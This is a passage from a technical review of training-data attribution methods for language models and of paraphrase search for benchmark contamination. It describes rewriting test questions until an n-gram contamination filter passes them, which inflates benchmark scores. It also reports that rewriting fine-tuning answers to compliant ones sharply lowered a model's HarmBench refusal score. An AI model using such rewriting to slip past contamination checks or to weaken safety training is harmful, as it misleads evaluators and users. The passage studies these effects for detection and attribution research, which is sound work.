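Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, repeated the rank test with stricter rewrites. They trained DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, on a small set of Wikipedia text and used single sentences as queries. For the two most distant types of query, they rejected any rewrite that used a name, identifier or long content word from the original. They also limited the share of words a rewrite could have in common with its source.

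The main subject of the paper is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The formula for Data Shapley assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most language models train with Adam, which takes smaller steps along parameters whose gradients are usually large. Ding and colleagues adapt the score accordingly. Leaving out a momentum term that does not depend on the current gradient of $z$, it is approximately

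$$\phi_t(z,q)\approx\eta_t\,c_t\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $v$ is a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, $c_t$ is a constant and the division is entry by entry. The effect resembles that of the inverse Hessian in the two-parameter example, since parameters with large typical gradients count for less.

The table gives the average rank of the original among about 1,000 training texts. A random ranking would average about 500.

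| Method | Near-copy | "Paraphrase" | "Significant paraphrase" | "Similar topic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley (Adam) | 3.4 | 6.6 | 96.6 | 69.4 |
| Data Shapley (plain) | 166.4 | 150.0 | 192.6 | 233.0 |
| Influence function | 140.8 | 151.8 | 152.6 | 150.4 |
| BM25 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 169.8 | 328.4 |

With the distinctive words gone, BM25 fell from first place to about 170th. This drop, which GPT-4's gentler rewrites did not produce, confirms that BM25's 1.6 in the earlier test depended on names. The Adam version of Data Shapley did best, but its average rank of 97 out of 1,000 is poor for finding the source. At the same rate, about 31,000 texts would rank above the original in a pool of 320,000.

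The Adam version also ranked the original higher for "similar topic" queries than for significant paraphrases. The labels are unreliable here, so this may not be evidence that the score follows something other than meaning. One original describes how Joseph Brooks loyalists briefly seized the arsenal again during the Brooks-Baxter War of 1874. The matching "similar topic" query describes a historical dispute in which opposing forces temporarily took over a military installation. This is a fair summary of the original without its details, and is much closer to a paraphrase than the violinist story is.

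Banning names can also remove information. "The Aloha State" can replace "Hawaii" because both refer to the same place, but "opposing forces" doesn't identify the followers of Joseph Brooks. Worledge and colleagues' strict test requires a paraphrase to keep the truth conditions of the original, and many of these rewrites would probably fail it. A vague query can match several training texts about equally well, so part of the drop in rank may be a correct response to the lost information.

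### When a method can't find an exact copy

The influence function and plain Data Shapley both ranked the original around 150th even when the query was nearly identical to it. The influence function's average hardly changed between types of query, which suggests that the query had little effect on the ranking. Because both methods failed even without rewording, these results can't be used to show that rewording hurts them.

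The mismatch with Adam, which Ding and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained with a version of Adam, and their plain scores ranked every near-copy first.

An older experiment suggests that gradient size matters. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a query almost identical to a training example should recover that example. They trained BERT-based classifiers, including one that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. They then used each training example as a query, either unchanged or with one random token added, replaced or removed. The table shows the percentage of queries for which each method ranked the original review first.

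| Method | Unchanged | Token added | Token replaced | Token removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, cosine | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 67.3 |
| Hidden states, dot product | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Gradients, cosine | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 65.3 |
| Gradients, dot product | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The dot product of gradients and the influence function almost never found an exact copy. A few training examples had such large gradients that they came first for any query. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients solved the problem, and a normalised version of the influence function found 95.8% of the unchanged reviews. (The paper's text lists gradient cosine among the failures, but its tables show that the plain dot product was the one that failed.)

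Removing a token from a text made its original much harder to find than replacing one did. With a second classifier, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, cosine similarity of hidden states found only 38.1% of the originals after a removal and all of them after a replacement. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The loss of the old token can't be the reason, because a replacement also removes it.

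These edits are not paraphrases. Taking "not" out of a review can reverse its meaning, and a random extra word usually adds nothing. The experiment is a useful first check on a method, because a low rank for a paraphrase means little if the method can't find an exact copy either.

### Choosing among five candidates

Hinterleitner and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a model's gradient are worth keeping, since a single gradient of their model takes up about 4.7 gigabytes. The model was a version of OLMo with 1.2 billion parameters and public training data. They tested it on 988 examples from its instruction data, each a prompt and an answer. They compared gradients by their cosine, so large gradients alone couldn't decide the results.

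They made two queries from each example:

1. In the paraphrased setting, GPT-4o-mini reworded both the prompt and the answer.
2. In the model-generated setting, OLMo received the reworded prompt and wrote a new answer of its own.

For each query, BM25 selected the five most similar training examples. If the original wasn't among them, the original replaced the least similar one. The method succeeded if, of the five, the original's gradient had the highest cosine similarity with the query's gradient. Guessing among the five would succeed 20% of the time.

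The full gradient identified the original for 99.3% of the paraphrased queries and 21.8% of the model-generated ones. With 988 queries, random guessing has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so 21.8% is indistinguishable from chance. The researchers then repeated the test with the gradient of one component at a time and averaged the results over the model's 16 layers.

| Part of the model | Paraphrased | Model-generated |
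|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| Table of token vectors | 99.3% | 23.1% |
| MLP, gate | 99.2% | 25.6% |
| MLP, up | 99.1% | 24.7% |
| MLP, down | 99.3% | 23.5% |
| Attention, query | 97.6% | 25.5% |
| Attention, output | 99.2% | 24.5% |
| Attention, key | 91.6% | 20.8% |
| Attention, value | 98.0% | 19.8% |

They also selected components greedily, adding at each step the one that improved accuracy most. With less than 5% of the parameters, accuracy on paraphrases rose to 99.8%. On model-generated answers, a small selection reached about 36%, well above the full gradient's accuracy. This suggests that the gradient contains a weak signal that most of the components obscure, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a few tokens can hold the useful part of a score. But they selected the components using the same queries on which they then measured accuracy. With 113 components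 to choose from, some of the gain is probably luck, and the selection would need to be tested on new queries.

Random projection, the usual way to compress gradients, did not help. It used 1% as many numbers as the full gradient and gave almost identical similarities, so it repeated the full gradient's mistakes. It also took over 900 hours of computing time in total, compared with about four for the greedy method.

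### How hard was the paraphrase test?

The test was easy in several ways, so its 99.3% success rate doesn't prove that gradients can identify paraphrases. The original had to be picked out from only four other examples, whereas a search of pretraining data has millions. Those four came from a pool of fewer than 1,000 examples, so even the closest four might have been about something else.

The rewriting was light as well. GPT-4o-mini turned "Can brain cells move?" into "Are brain cells capable of moving?", which keeps the subject and the verb. Its instructions were to reword the text without altering the content, with no limit on how many of the original words it could keep. The median answer was 369 tokens long, which left many places where names and technical terms could remain unchanged.

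Another hint that shared words were enough comes from the table of token vectors. The gradient for this table alone did as well as the full gradient, although texts score highly on it mainly by having tokens in common. This isn't conclusive, because the model seems to use the same table to predict its next word, so the gradient also reflects the predicted words. Hinterleitner and colleagues compare gradients only with other versions of the gradient. The obvious missing comparison is to rank the same five candidates with BM25. If BM25 also found 99% of the originals, the gradients would have added nothing.

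They attribute the few failures mainly to bad queries. For example, when GPT-4o-mini was asked to reword a prompt that requested a translation from German, it supplied the translation instead. The resulting query no longer meant the same as the original, so the failure to match them is weak evidence against the gradient method.

### Why the model's own answers are different

The failure on model-generated answers is harder to interpret, because a new answer to the same question may not be a paraphrase of the original. Hinterleitner and colleagues argue that a paraphrase should change the model in much the same way as its original, so any sound gradient method should be able to match the two. This is reasonable for a paraphrase, but when asked whether brain cells can move, OLMo might discuss different cells, give different examples or get the answer wrong. The prompt would still match, but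 the answer would usually supply most of the gradient, since the median prompt was only 21 tokens long.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect low scores. Suppose that the model draws its answer $y$ at random according to its own probabilities $p(y)$. The gradients of the possible answers then cancel out on average:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)=\sum_y\nabla p(y)=\nabla\sum_y p(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

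The probabilities always add up to 1, so a training step that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely. The dot product with any training text therefore averages exactly zero over all the answers the model might have given, weighted by their probabilities. The original scores above zero only if the model gives an answer that training on the original would make more likely. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients changes the weights in this average, so the result isn't exact for the cosine, but making some answers more likely still makes others less likely. An answer that GPT-4o-mini rewrote from the original isn't drawn from OLMo's probabilities, and training on the original would probably make it more likely.

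People who use attribution usually want to trace a model's own output, so in that respect the setting with 21.8% accuracy is more realistic than the one with 99.3%. But it lacks a reliable label, because the original example may have had little to do with the new answer. It might have taught the model a style, or nothing that affected this question.

In the model-generated setting, accuracy also varied by depth. It was highest in the first and last layers and lower in the middle, although the layer-by-layer derivation and the tests by Vitel and Chhabra gave some reason to expect the middle layers to be more accurate. On paraphrases, all depths did so well that the test could not separate them. The only evidence against the middle layers therefore comes from queries that may not be paraphrases.

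The experiment would be much more informative if judges first marked which of the 988 new answers restate the original, and the researchers then reported accuracy for those alone. Low accuracy on that subset would mean that the method misses paraphrases. The researchers could also use Ding and colleagues' list of banned words, but require that each name be replaced with a description that identifies the same thing.

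## Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

When an influence method ranks restatements of a fact low, it may have missed their influence, or the model may have learned the fact mostly from other text. To tell which, researchers need to know both what a passage states and how it affects the model. Chang and colleagues measured both for an 8-billion-parameter model and searched all of its training data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained much smaller models with and without the sentences about a fact.

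Chang and colleagues trained their model on C4, which contains 365 million passages of English web text, or about 160 billion tokens. Their queries were 5,415 facts from TREx, which is also the source of the real facts in FTRACE. Each query was a prompt such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", followed by the correct answer. They chose similar numbers of rare and common facts, and the model answered about 3,800 of them correctly.

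### How TrackStar scores a passage

Their method, TrackStar, compares gradients by their cosine after several corrections. It turns each text into a vector in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, over all tokens for a training passage and over the answer alone for a query. TrackStar leaves out the table of token vectors, so it lacks that layer's built-in preference for shared words.
2. Divide each entry by $\sqrt V$, the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the optimizer recorded during training. Otherwise a few parameters with unusually large gradients would dominate the score.
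3. Multiply by a random matrix $P$, which compresses billions of entries to 65,536 and roughly preserves dot products. The compressed gradients for C4 still take up 87 terabytes.
4. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ records how the compressed entries vary together. This shrinks the directions in which many gradients are large.
5. Divide by the length of the result, so that long passages have no advantage.

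In symbols,

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

Because $R^{-1/2}$ appears in both vectors, their dot product contains $R^{-1}$, which takes the place of the inverse Hessian in an influence function.

Earlier methods estimate $R$ from training texts alone. When Chang and colleagues tried this, passages that mimicked the template of the prompts still ranked high. They therefore mixed in the gradients of the queries:

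$$R=\lambda R_{\text{queries}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{training}}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.99 for C4, which shrinks roughly the 1,000 directions that matter most across the queries as a group. A toy case with two directions, the first for the prompt's wording and the second for the fact, shows why this could help a paraphrase rank higher. The query's gradient is (10, 1). A passage that only imitates the prompt has the gradient (10, 0), and a passage that states the fact in other words has (1, 1). The imitation ranks first because its cosine with the query is 0.995, while the restatement's is 0.77. Dividing the first entry of every gradient by 10 lowers the imitation's cosine to 0.71 and leaves the restatement's at 0.77, so the restatement now ranks first.

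The correction needs a set of queries that share a template, which someone tracing a single output may not have. In a search of TREx sentences, TrackStar's MRR was 0.365 with the mixture and 0.295 with the training texts alone.

### Finding the fact and changing the answer

C4 has no labels for which passages state which facts, so Chang and colleagues had a language model read the retrieved passages, three sentences at a time, and judge whether they supported the fact. They found 13 errors in a check of 100 passages the model had accepted and 11 in a check of 100 it had rejected. The model can accept a passage that rewords a name, while the TREx labels rarely count such passages. But it read only the passages that the methods retrieved, so nobody knows how many heavy paraphrases in C4 were missed by all of the methods.

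| Method | MRR | Queries with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Tail-patch score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko (embedding similarity) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| Gradients, dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. But one training step on a passage from TrackStar raised the probability of the correct answer 2.5 times as much as a step on one from BM25, and nearly four times as much as a step on one from Gecko. The plain dot product of gradients often retrieved long, irrelevant passages, and normalisation accounts for most of the difference between it and the other gradient scores.

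A second search, of 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts in TREx, makes it less likely that BM25's tail-patch score was low simply because it retrieved the wrong statements. Training on the sentences that TREx marks as stating the fact raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.41 for BM25's results, 0.31 for Gecko's and 0.90 for TrackStar's. So even a perfect search for the marked sentences would have found text that affected the model less than TrackStar's results did.

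TrackStar leads on the top result alone as well as on the average over ten results. For the top result, it scored 1.90 points, compared with 0.81 for BM25 and 0.94 for Gecko.

Chang and colleagues also lightly reworded the prompts, for example from "[name] was born in the city of:" to "The birthplace of [name] is". BM25's MRR on the TREx sentences hardly changed (0.592 to 0.603) because the new prompts kept the names. Gecko's fell from 0.620 to 0.579, and that of TrackStar, the gradient method, fell the most, from 0.365 to 0.299. The new prompts also constrained the answer less than the originals, so wording may not be the only reason for TrackStar's drop.

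### Searching everything instead of a small pool

When Chang and colleagues used a small pool like those in FTRACE, with 300 distractors per query, TRAK's MRR was 0.401. When TRAK ranked all 19.6 million TREx sentences, its MRR fell to 0.001.

Some fall was expected, since a larger pool can only push a source down the ranking, but TRAK also had a flaw that didn't show up in the small pool. The method corrects for how well the model already predicts a text, but it applies a single correction to the whole text, based on an average over its tokens. Correcting each token separately raised the MRR on the full collection from 0.001 to 0.122. Normalisation would have helped too. A method with a serious fault can therefore still do well against a few hundred candidates, which is another reason to give less weight to the 99.3% that gradients scored in Hinterleitner and colleagues' test with five candidates.

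### Influential passages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's results by which names they contained, to see what it had retrieved besides passages that state the fact. For facts whose two entities occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the top ten results supported the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Across all queries, 62% of the results contained at least part of the answer.

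| Query and answer | Passage among TrackStar's top results | Possible connection |
|---|---|---|
| Disneyland is named after Walt Disney | Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw | same relation, different entities |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch | he was born in Amsterdam | supports the answer by inference |
| Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa | biography of a professor named Alemayehu Mariam | shared first name, from which a model might guess a country |
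| Cadillac was formed in Detroit | announcement of a podcast about comics | none apparent |

The Amsterdam passage has the same role as the Honolulu sentence in the Obama example. A model could learn from the Gerlaw City passage that people's names tend to follow "is named after", and that place names often resemble the names of the people they honour. A language model could reasonably learn from these passages, but none of them paraphrases the query.

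The podcast is probably an error. Chang and colleagues often saw long or repetitive passages in such cases, including one that repeated "only available in English" many times for a query whose answer was "English". They suspect that weak matches add up over a passage and outscore a better source whose gradient has shrunk through saturation. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a few tokens provide the evidence and the rest dilute it.

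Supporting passages were less common in the results for the most frequent facts (at least 10,000 joint mentions). Saturation may be part of the reason, but some of these "facts" came from faulty data, such as the claim that a place called "City" is in a particular country.

When the model's answer was marked wrong, the influential passages sometimes showed that the label was at fault. Chang and colleagues took 1,592 queries that the model had been marked wrong on and traced the answers it gave. For 28.5% of these queries, they found a passage that supported the model's answer, often because the query had two correct answers. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the dataset listed him as a comedian.

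The passages TrackStar retrieved stated the fact more often as model size increased from 154 million to 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and as training went on. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact. Compression probably didn't produce the trend, because it restricted the largest model the most. That model's scores were still rising at 65,536 dimensions, while the smaller models' scores had begun to level off. But even at 8 billion parameters, TrackStar's MRR on C4 was half of BM25's. Current models are far larger, and we can't tell from these three sizes whether the gap eventually closes.

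### Removing the evidence and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues removed evidence from the training data and kept the queries that only the model trained on the full data got right. They trained GPT-2-style models with about 125 million or 356 million parameters on up to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text, and another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

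They then ranked the training sentences by an influence contrast, which is a sentence's influence on the correct version of a pair, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus its influence on the incorrect version, "The boy hurt herself". The subtraction should mostly cancel out influence that comes from the shared words "the boy hurt". The method's precision is the share of the top ten sentences that belong to the removed evidence.

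They tested four grammatical phenomena. The table gives the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, with K-FAC as the influence method.

| Phenomenon | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy with all the data | Accuracy after removal | Precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
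| Question structure | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30.3% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so removal eliminated most or all of what the models had learned about three of the phenomena. K-FAC beat TrackStar and plain gradient similarity on all four phenomena. Many of the sentences counted as misses were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but could teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns.

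When K-FAC did find sentences with the right phenomenon, they usually contained the same word as the query. For negative polarity, only about 30% of the relevant sentences used a different expression, such as "ever" for a query with "anymore". For reflexives and questions, under 3% did. This looks like a preference for exact words, although the choice between "himself" and "herself" does depend on the particular word.

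BM25 identified the evidence for reflexives perfectly because of how the contrast was constructed. The two versions of the sentence differ in one word, so subtracting their BM25 scores cancels out the shared words and amounts to a search for "himself".

### A small drop that hides larger changes

Sindlinger and colleagues took their facts from BEAR, a benchmark that words each fact in three ways, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the correct answer first under all three wordings. They considered only facts whose two entities occurred together at least ten times in the corpus, which left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

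For every such fact that a model had learned, they removed all sentences that mentioned both entities, including by common aliases. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of them if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. They kept other mentions of common entities such as France, because removing them would have changed the corpus too much.

Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. A calculation from the published percentages and counts shows that the changes in which facts the models got right were larger than these small drops.

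| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known with all the data | 113 | about 660 |
| Known before but not after removal | 52 | 261 |
| Still known after removal | 61 | about 400 |
| Newly known after removal | about 30 | about 160 |

The models got 40% to 46% of the facts wrong that they had previously gotten right, so the removed sentences probably mattered a good deal. But the models still got more than half right, even though the filter was supposed to have removed the evidence for them. The filter may have missed wordings such as "the Aloha State" for Hawaii. A model could also get an answer right from general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common.

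The newly known facts need another explanation, because the researchers hadn't removed the evidence for them. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to competition between answers. For example, with Warsaw gone from much of the corpus, the model might give Prague instead of Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance may also have contributed. The two models started from the same parameters but were trained on their data in different orders, which would make them disagree about some facts even if the data were identical. The researchers could have counted such disagreements by training a second model on all the data.

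The influence methods did worse on facts than on most of the grammar. Their top-ten precision was at most 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia, although 100% was possible because each fact had at least ten sentences to find. The methods still did much better than chance, since these sentences were among about 5 million.

### Missed restatements or other sources?

Of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten for influence on the Wikipedia model, 19% contained both entities and 66% contained only one. For a fact about Paris and France, for example, most of the sentences would mention just Paris or just France. Few can have restated the fact in the ordinary sense, and even a sentence with both names might not state how the two are related.

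One explanation is that K-FAC missed the restatements. The models needed the removed sentences to answer these queries, yet K-FAC filled most of the top ten with other text. Some of its choices look like errors. About 22% of the sentences it chose had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

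Not all the removed sentences were restatements. The filter also removed sentences that mentioned a less common entity without the other one. When K-FAC ranked such a sentence first, it had found part of the removed evidence, but Sindlinger and colleagues counted the result as a miss when they calculated precision. The reported precision therefore understates how much removed text the method found, though it is still a fair measure of how often the method found sentences with both names.

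The other explanation is that the models learned a large part of these facts from text that doesn't state them. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Dai and colleagues that supports this for grammar. The study looked at influential sentences that its filters for a grammatical phenomenon had not matched. Removing them lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random sentences did, so filters based on the expected form of the evidence had missed some of the real evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Oba and colleagues, whose models learned made-up words from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

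Each explanation is probably right for some facts, but the experiment can't separate them because its filter removed statements and single mentions together. Two more models would help separate them, one trained without the sentences that contain both entities and one trained without an equal number of single mentions. If the first model lost far more facts, K-FAC's higher scores for single mentions would be a mistake. If both models lost about the same number, those scores would be largely correct.

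### What one extra training step can show

TrackStar's passages had higher tail-patch scores than statements of the fact, meaning they changed the model more, which suggests that the model relies on other sources, but the test favours gradient methods. One small training step on a passage lowers the query's loss roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn relies on this approximation, and TrackStar computes nearly the same quantity before compression and normalisation. BM25 doesn't use gradients, so it would be surprising if it won. Being close to that quantity doesn't guarantee a high score, however, because the plain dot product is even closer and scored almost nothing on C4. Chang and colleagues conclude that TrackStar's corrections remove noise from the scores. It may also matter that their optimizer limits the size of each step, which would stop a long passage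 from having an effect in proportion to its large gradient.

A second problem is that the extra step comes after training has finished, when the model may have nothing left to learn from a restatement that taught it a fact. Splitting Chang and colleagues' results for the TREx sentences by whether the model already knew the fact shows how much this matters.

| Training passages | Facts the model knew | Facts it got wrong |
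|---|---|---|
| Sentences marked as stating the fact | +0.32 | +1.10 |
| BM25 | +0.30 | +0.66 |
| Gecko | +0.21 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | +0.69 | +1.42 |

TrackStar's passages had 2.2 times the effect of the marked sentences for facts that the model knew, but only 1.3 times for facts that it got wrong. Much of TrackStar's advantage over plain statements therefore comes from facts the model already knew, for which another restatement is largely redundant.

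### What retraining can show

Retraining without a passage avoids this problem, since the new model never sees it. But it compares two training runs, and runs differ for reasons unrelated to the passage. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the output of one run on a set of texts $S$ as

$$f_q(S,\xi)=F_q(S)+\varepsilon_q(S,\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the random choices in training, such as the order of the data, $F_q(S)$ is the average output over all such choices, and $\varepsilon_q$ is the noise. All queries to a model share the same training run, so their noise is correlated. Testing more facts on the same pair of models doesn't average out this noise the way training more models would. This applies to Sindlinger and colleagues' 261 lost facts, which all come from a single comparison. The researchers list the single run as a limitation.

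The noise can be large. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports three runs of reinforcement learning with identical settings, in which the strength of the learned behaviour was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. The direction of the gradient identified the responsible training examples in some runs but not others. For one model, generating a fresh set of outputs was enough to reverse the result. Reinforcement learning may be less stable than pretraining, because the model generates its own training examples, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much fact learning varies.

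Researchers can reduce the noise by pairing runs, so that the model with the passage and the model without it share the same random choices. If the two outputs have a correlation of $\rho$ and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then over $n$ pairs the average difference has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

In the example of ten restatements, measuring the effect of one text took about 200 unpaired models on each side. With a correlation of 0.9, 20 pairs would be enough. The correlation may be much lower in practice, because small differences between two runs can grow during training.

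Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, used pairing to test two compressed influence methods on GPT-2 with 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 examples, one at a time, and trained 50 pairs of models for each. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for their own method and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier one. The scores carry information about single examples, but they leave much of the ranking unexplained even in a task this small. Repeated retraining was impractical for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so they relied on tail-patch scores instead.

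An average over many runs can also hide an effect. Suppose every model trained with a passage gives "Hawaii" a probability of 0.6, while without the passage half of the models give it 0.9 and half give it 0.3. The average is 0.6 in both cases, but removing the passage changes the probability in every model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as a change in the whole distribution of outputs. In a small curve-fitting task, they found one training point whose removal shifted the average prediction the most, and another whose removal barely shifted the average but made predictions vary far more between runs. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate such changes in the distribution.

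Someone investigating a particular model may not care about other possible training runs. *Position* (2026) points out that reshuffling the data and retraining measures something different from each example's effect on one finished model. That model was trained on the data in a particular order, and examples seen later in training tend to have more influence. A paraphrase could therefore have a large effect on a model if it happened to come last in training, but little effect on average across reshuffled runs.

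Deleting training examples can have little effect even when a method has picked out relevant ones. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They selected 2.5% of the data and retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, keeping the data order fixed. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the models' behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did.

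The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. On HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are better, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 with its original data. Deleting the examples that supposedly helped lowered the score to 0.825, as did deleting those that supposedly hurt, and deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. But when the researchers changed the answers in the supposedly helpful examples to compliant ones, the score fell to 0.416, compared with 0.631 after the same change to random examples.

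An engineer who deletes the top-ranked passages for a fact and gets the same answer can't conclude that the ranking was wrong, because the remaining data can still teach the original behaviour. Rewriting the passages teaches a different behaviour, but it doesn't identify the original source either. As Luo and colleagues note, rewriting changes the gradient that an example contributes, so its effect doesn't test what the influence score predicted for the original text.

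## Reworded benchmark questions in training corpora

Developers of language models already search their training data for reworded questions from the benchmarks they use to test their models. This contamination is a practical test of paraphrase search because the searcher knows exactly which text to look for, and a leaked question raises the model's score, which is easy to measure.

Many developers still look only for shared words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a filter based on 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive words or tokens. The filter compares all the training data with 208 benchmarks, gives rare matching 8-grams more weight and removes documents whose overlap score is at least 0.85. In the most contaminated part of the data, it removed 0.026% of documents. The report acknowledges that the filter won't find paraphrased or translated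 questions, so the low removal rate doesn't measure how many of those remain.

### Rewriting a test until the filter passes it

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how much training on reworded questions can affect benchmark scores. They had a language model such as GPT-4 reword three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained models with 13 billion parameters on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals.

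| Benchmark | Score before | Score after training on the rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Rewording the test questions did little to stop contamination from raising scores. Even a model trained on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions and answer options scored 80.9%. But the models trained on little except the reworded questions, and those for MMLU went through them 16 times, so these figures show the effect contamination can have in an extreme case.

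Yang and colleagues compared filters on 200 pairs of questions. Half the pairs were a question and its rewrite, and half were random. The table gives each filter's F1 score on the English rewrites, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the filter found none of them.

| Filter | Abstract algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity, English model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
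| Embedding similarity, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Embedding search, then a language-model judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The first row has zeros because the rewriting program checked each rewrite against a filter and asked for another whenever the filter caught it. The row shows that rewrites that pass are easy to produce, but not how often they occur in ordinary web text. The embedding results are more informative. The English model found nearly all the English rewrites in two subjects but almost none of the Chinese translations. The multilingual model found nearly all the translations but missed most of the English rewrites in US history.

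### Why a similarity threshold fails

An embedding filter counts two texts as a match when their similarity exceeds a cut-off. A single cut-off works for all subjects only if every rewrite, in any subject, scores higher than every pair of different questions. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities between different questions in the same subject, and the ranges varied too much across subjects for a single cut-off to work. A cut-off of 0.8 suits abstract algebra but misses rewrites in sociology. At 0.4, the filter flags many algebra questions that merely resemble each other, probably because they share a small technical vocabulary.

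Yang and colleagues use ranks instead of a cut-off. For each test question, an embedding search returns the *k* closest training texts, and GPT-4 decides whether any of them is a rewrite. FASTTRACK similarly uses a method that needs little computation to choose which texts a language model will read. Yang and colleagues also considered influence functions, which could rank the training texts for a person to check, but rejected them because they require too much computation.

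In samples of real training data, the GPT-4 judge found rewrites of 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems in 4 gigabytes of The Stack, a collection of source code. It found rewrites of 21 in CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI model. For CodeAlpaca, the judge saw only the closest text for each problem, so the count excludes any rewrite that ranked lower. The mathematics benchmark MATH has reworded questions across its own training and test sets. Its test set includes "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and its training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

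Some current pipelines still use a similarity threshold to decide which pairs a language model will judge. *IronLLM* (2026) describes one that sends pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a language model and then to human inspectors, so a reworded question that scores 0.79 never reaches either.

### Duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched much more text with a newer embedding model. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, the examples that turn a raw model into an assistant. This came to about 260 gigabytes in five datasets.

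For two programming benchmarks, the researchers took the 0.1% of texts in each dataset with the highest cosine similarity to each problem. Gemini 3 Flash then judged either the closest 100 of these or a random 100, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash flagged. For the other two benchmarks in the table, the researchers mainly inspected the closest matches themselves.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions with a duplicate |
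|---|---|---|
| MBPP | short Python tasks | 100% |
| CodeForces | competition programming | 75.9% |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | at least 49.5%, as exact copies |
| MuSR | murder mysteries | none found |

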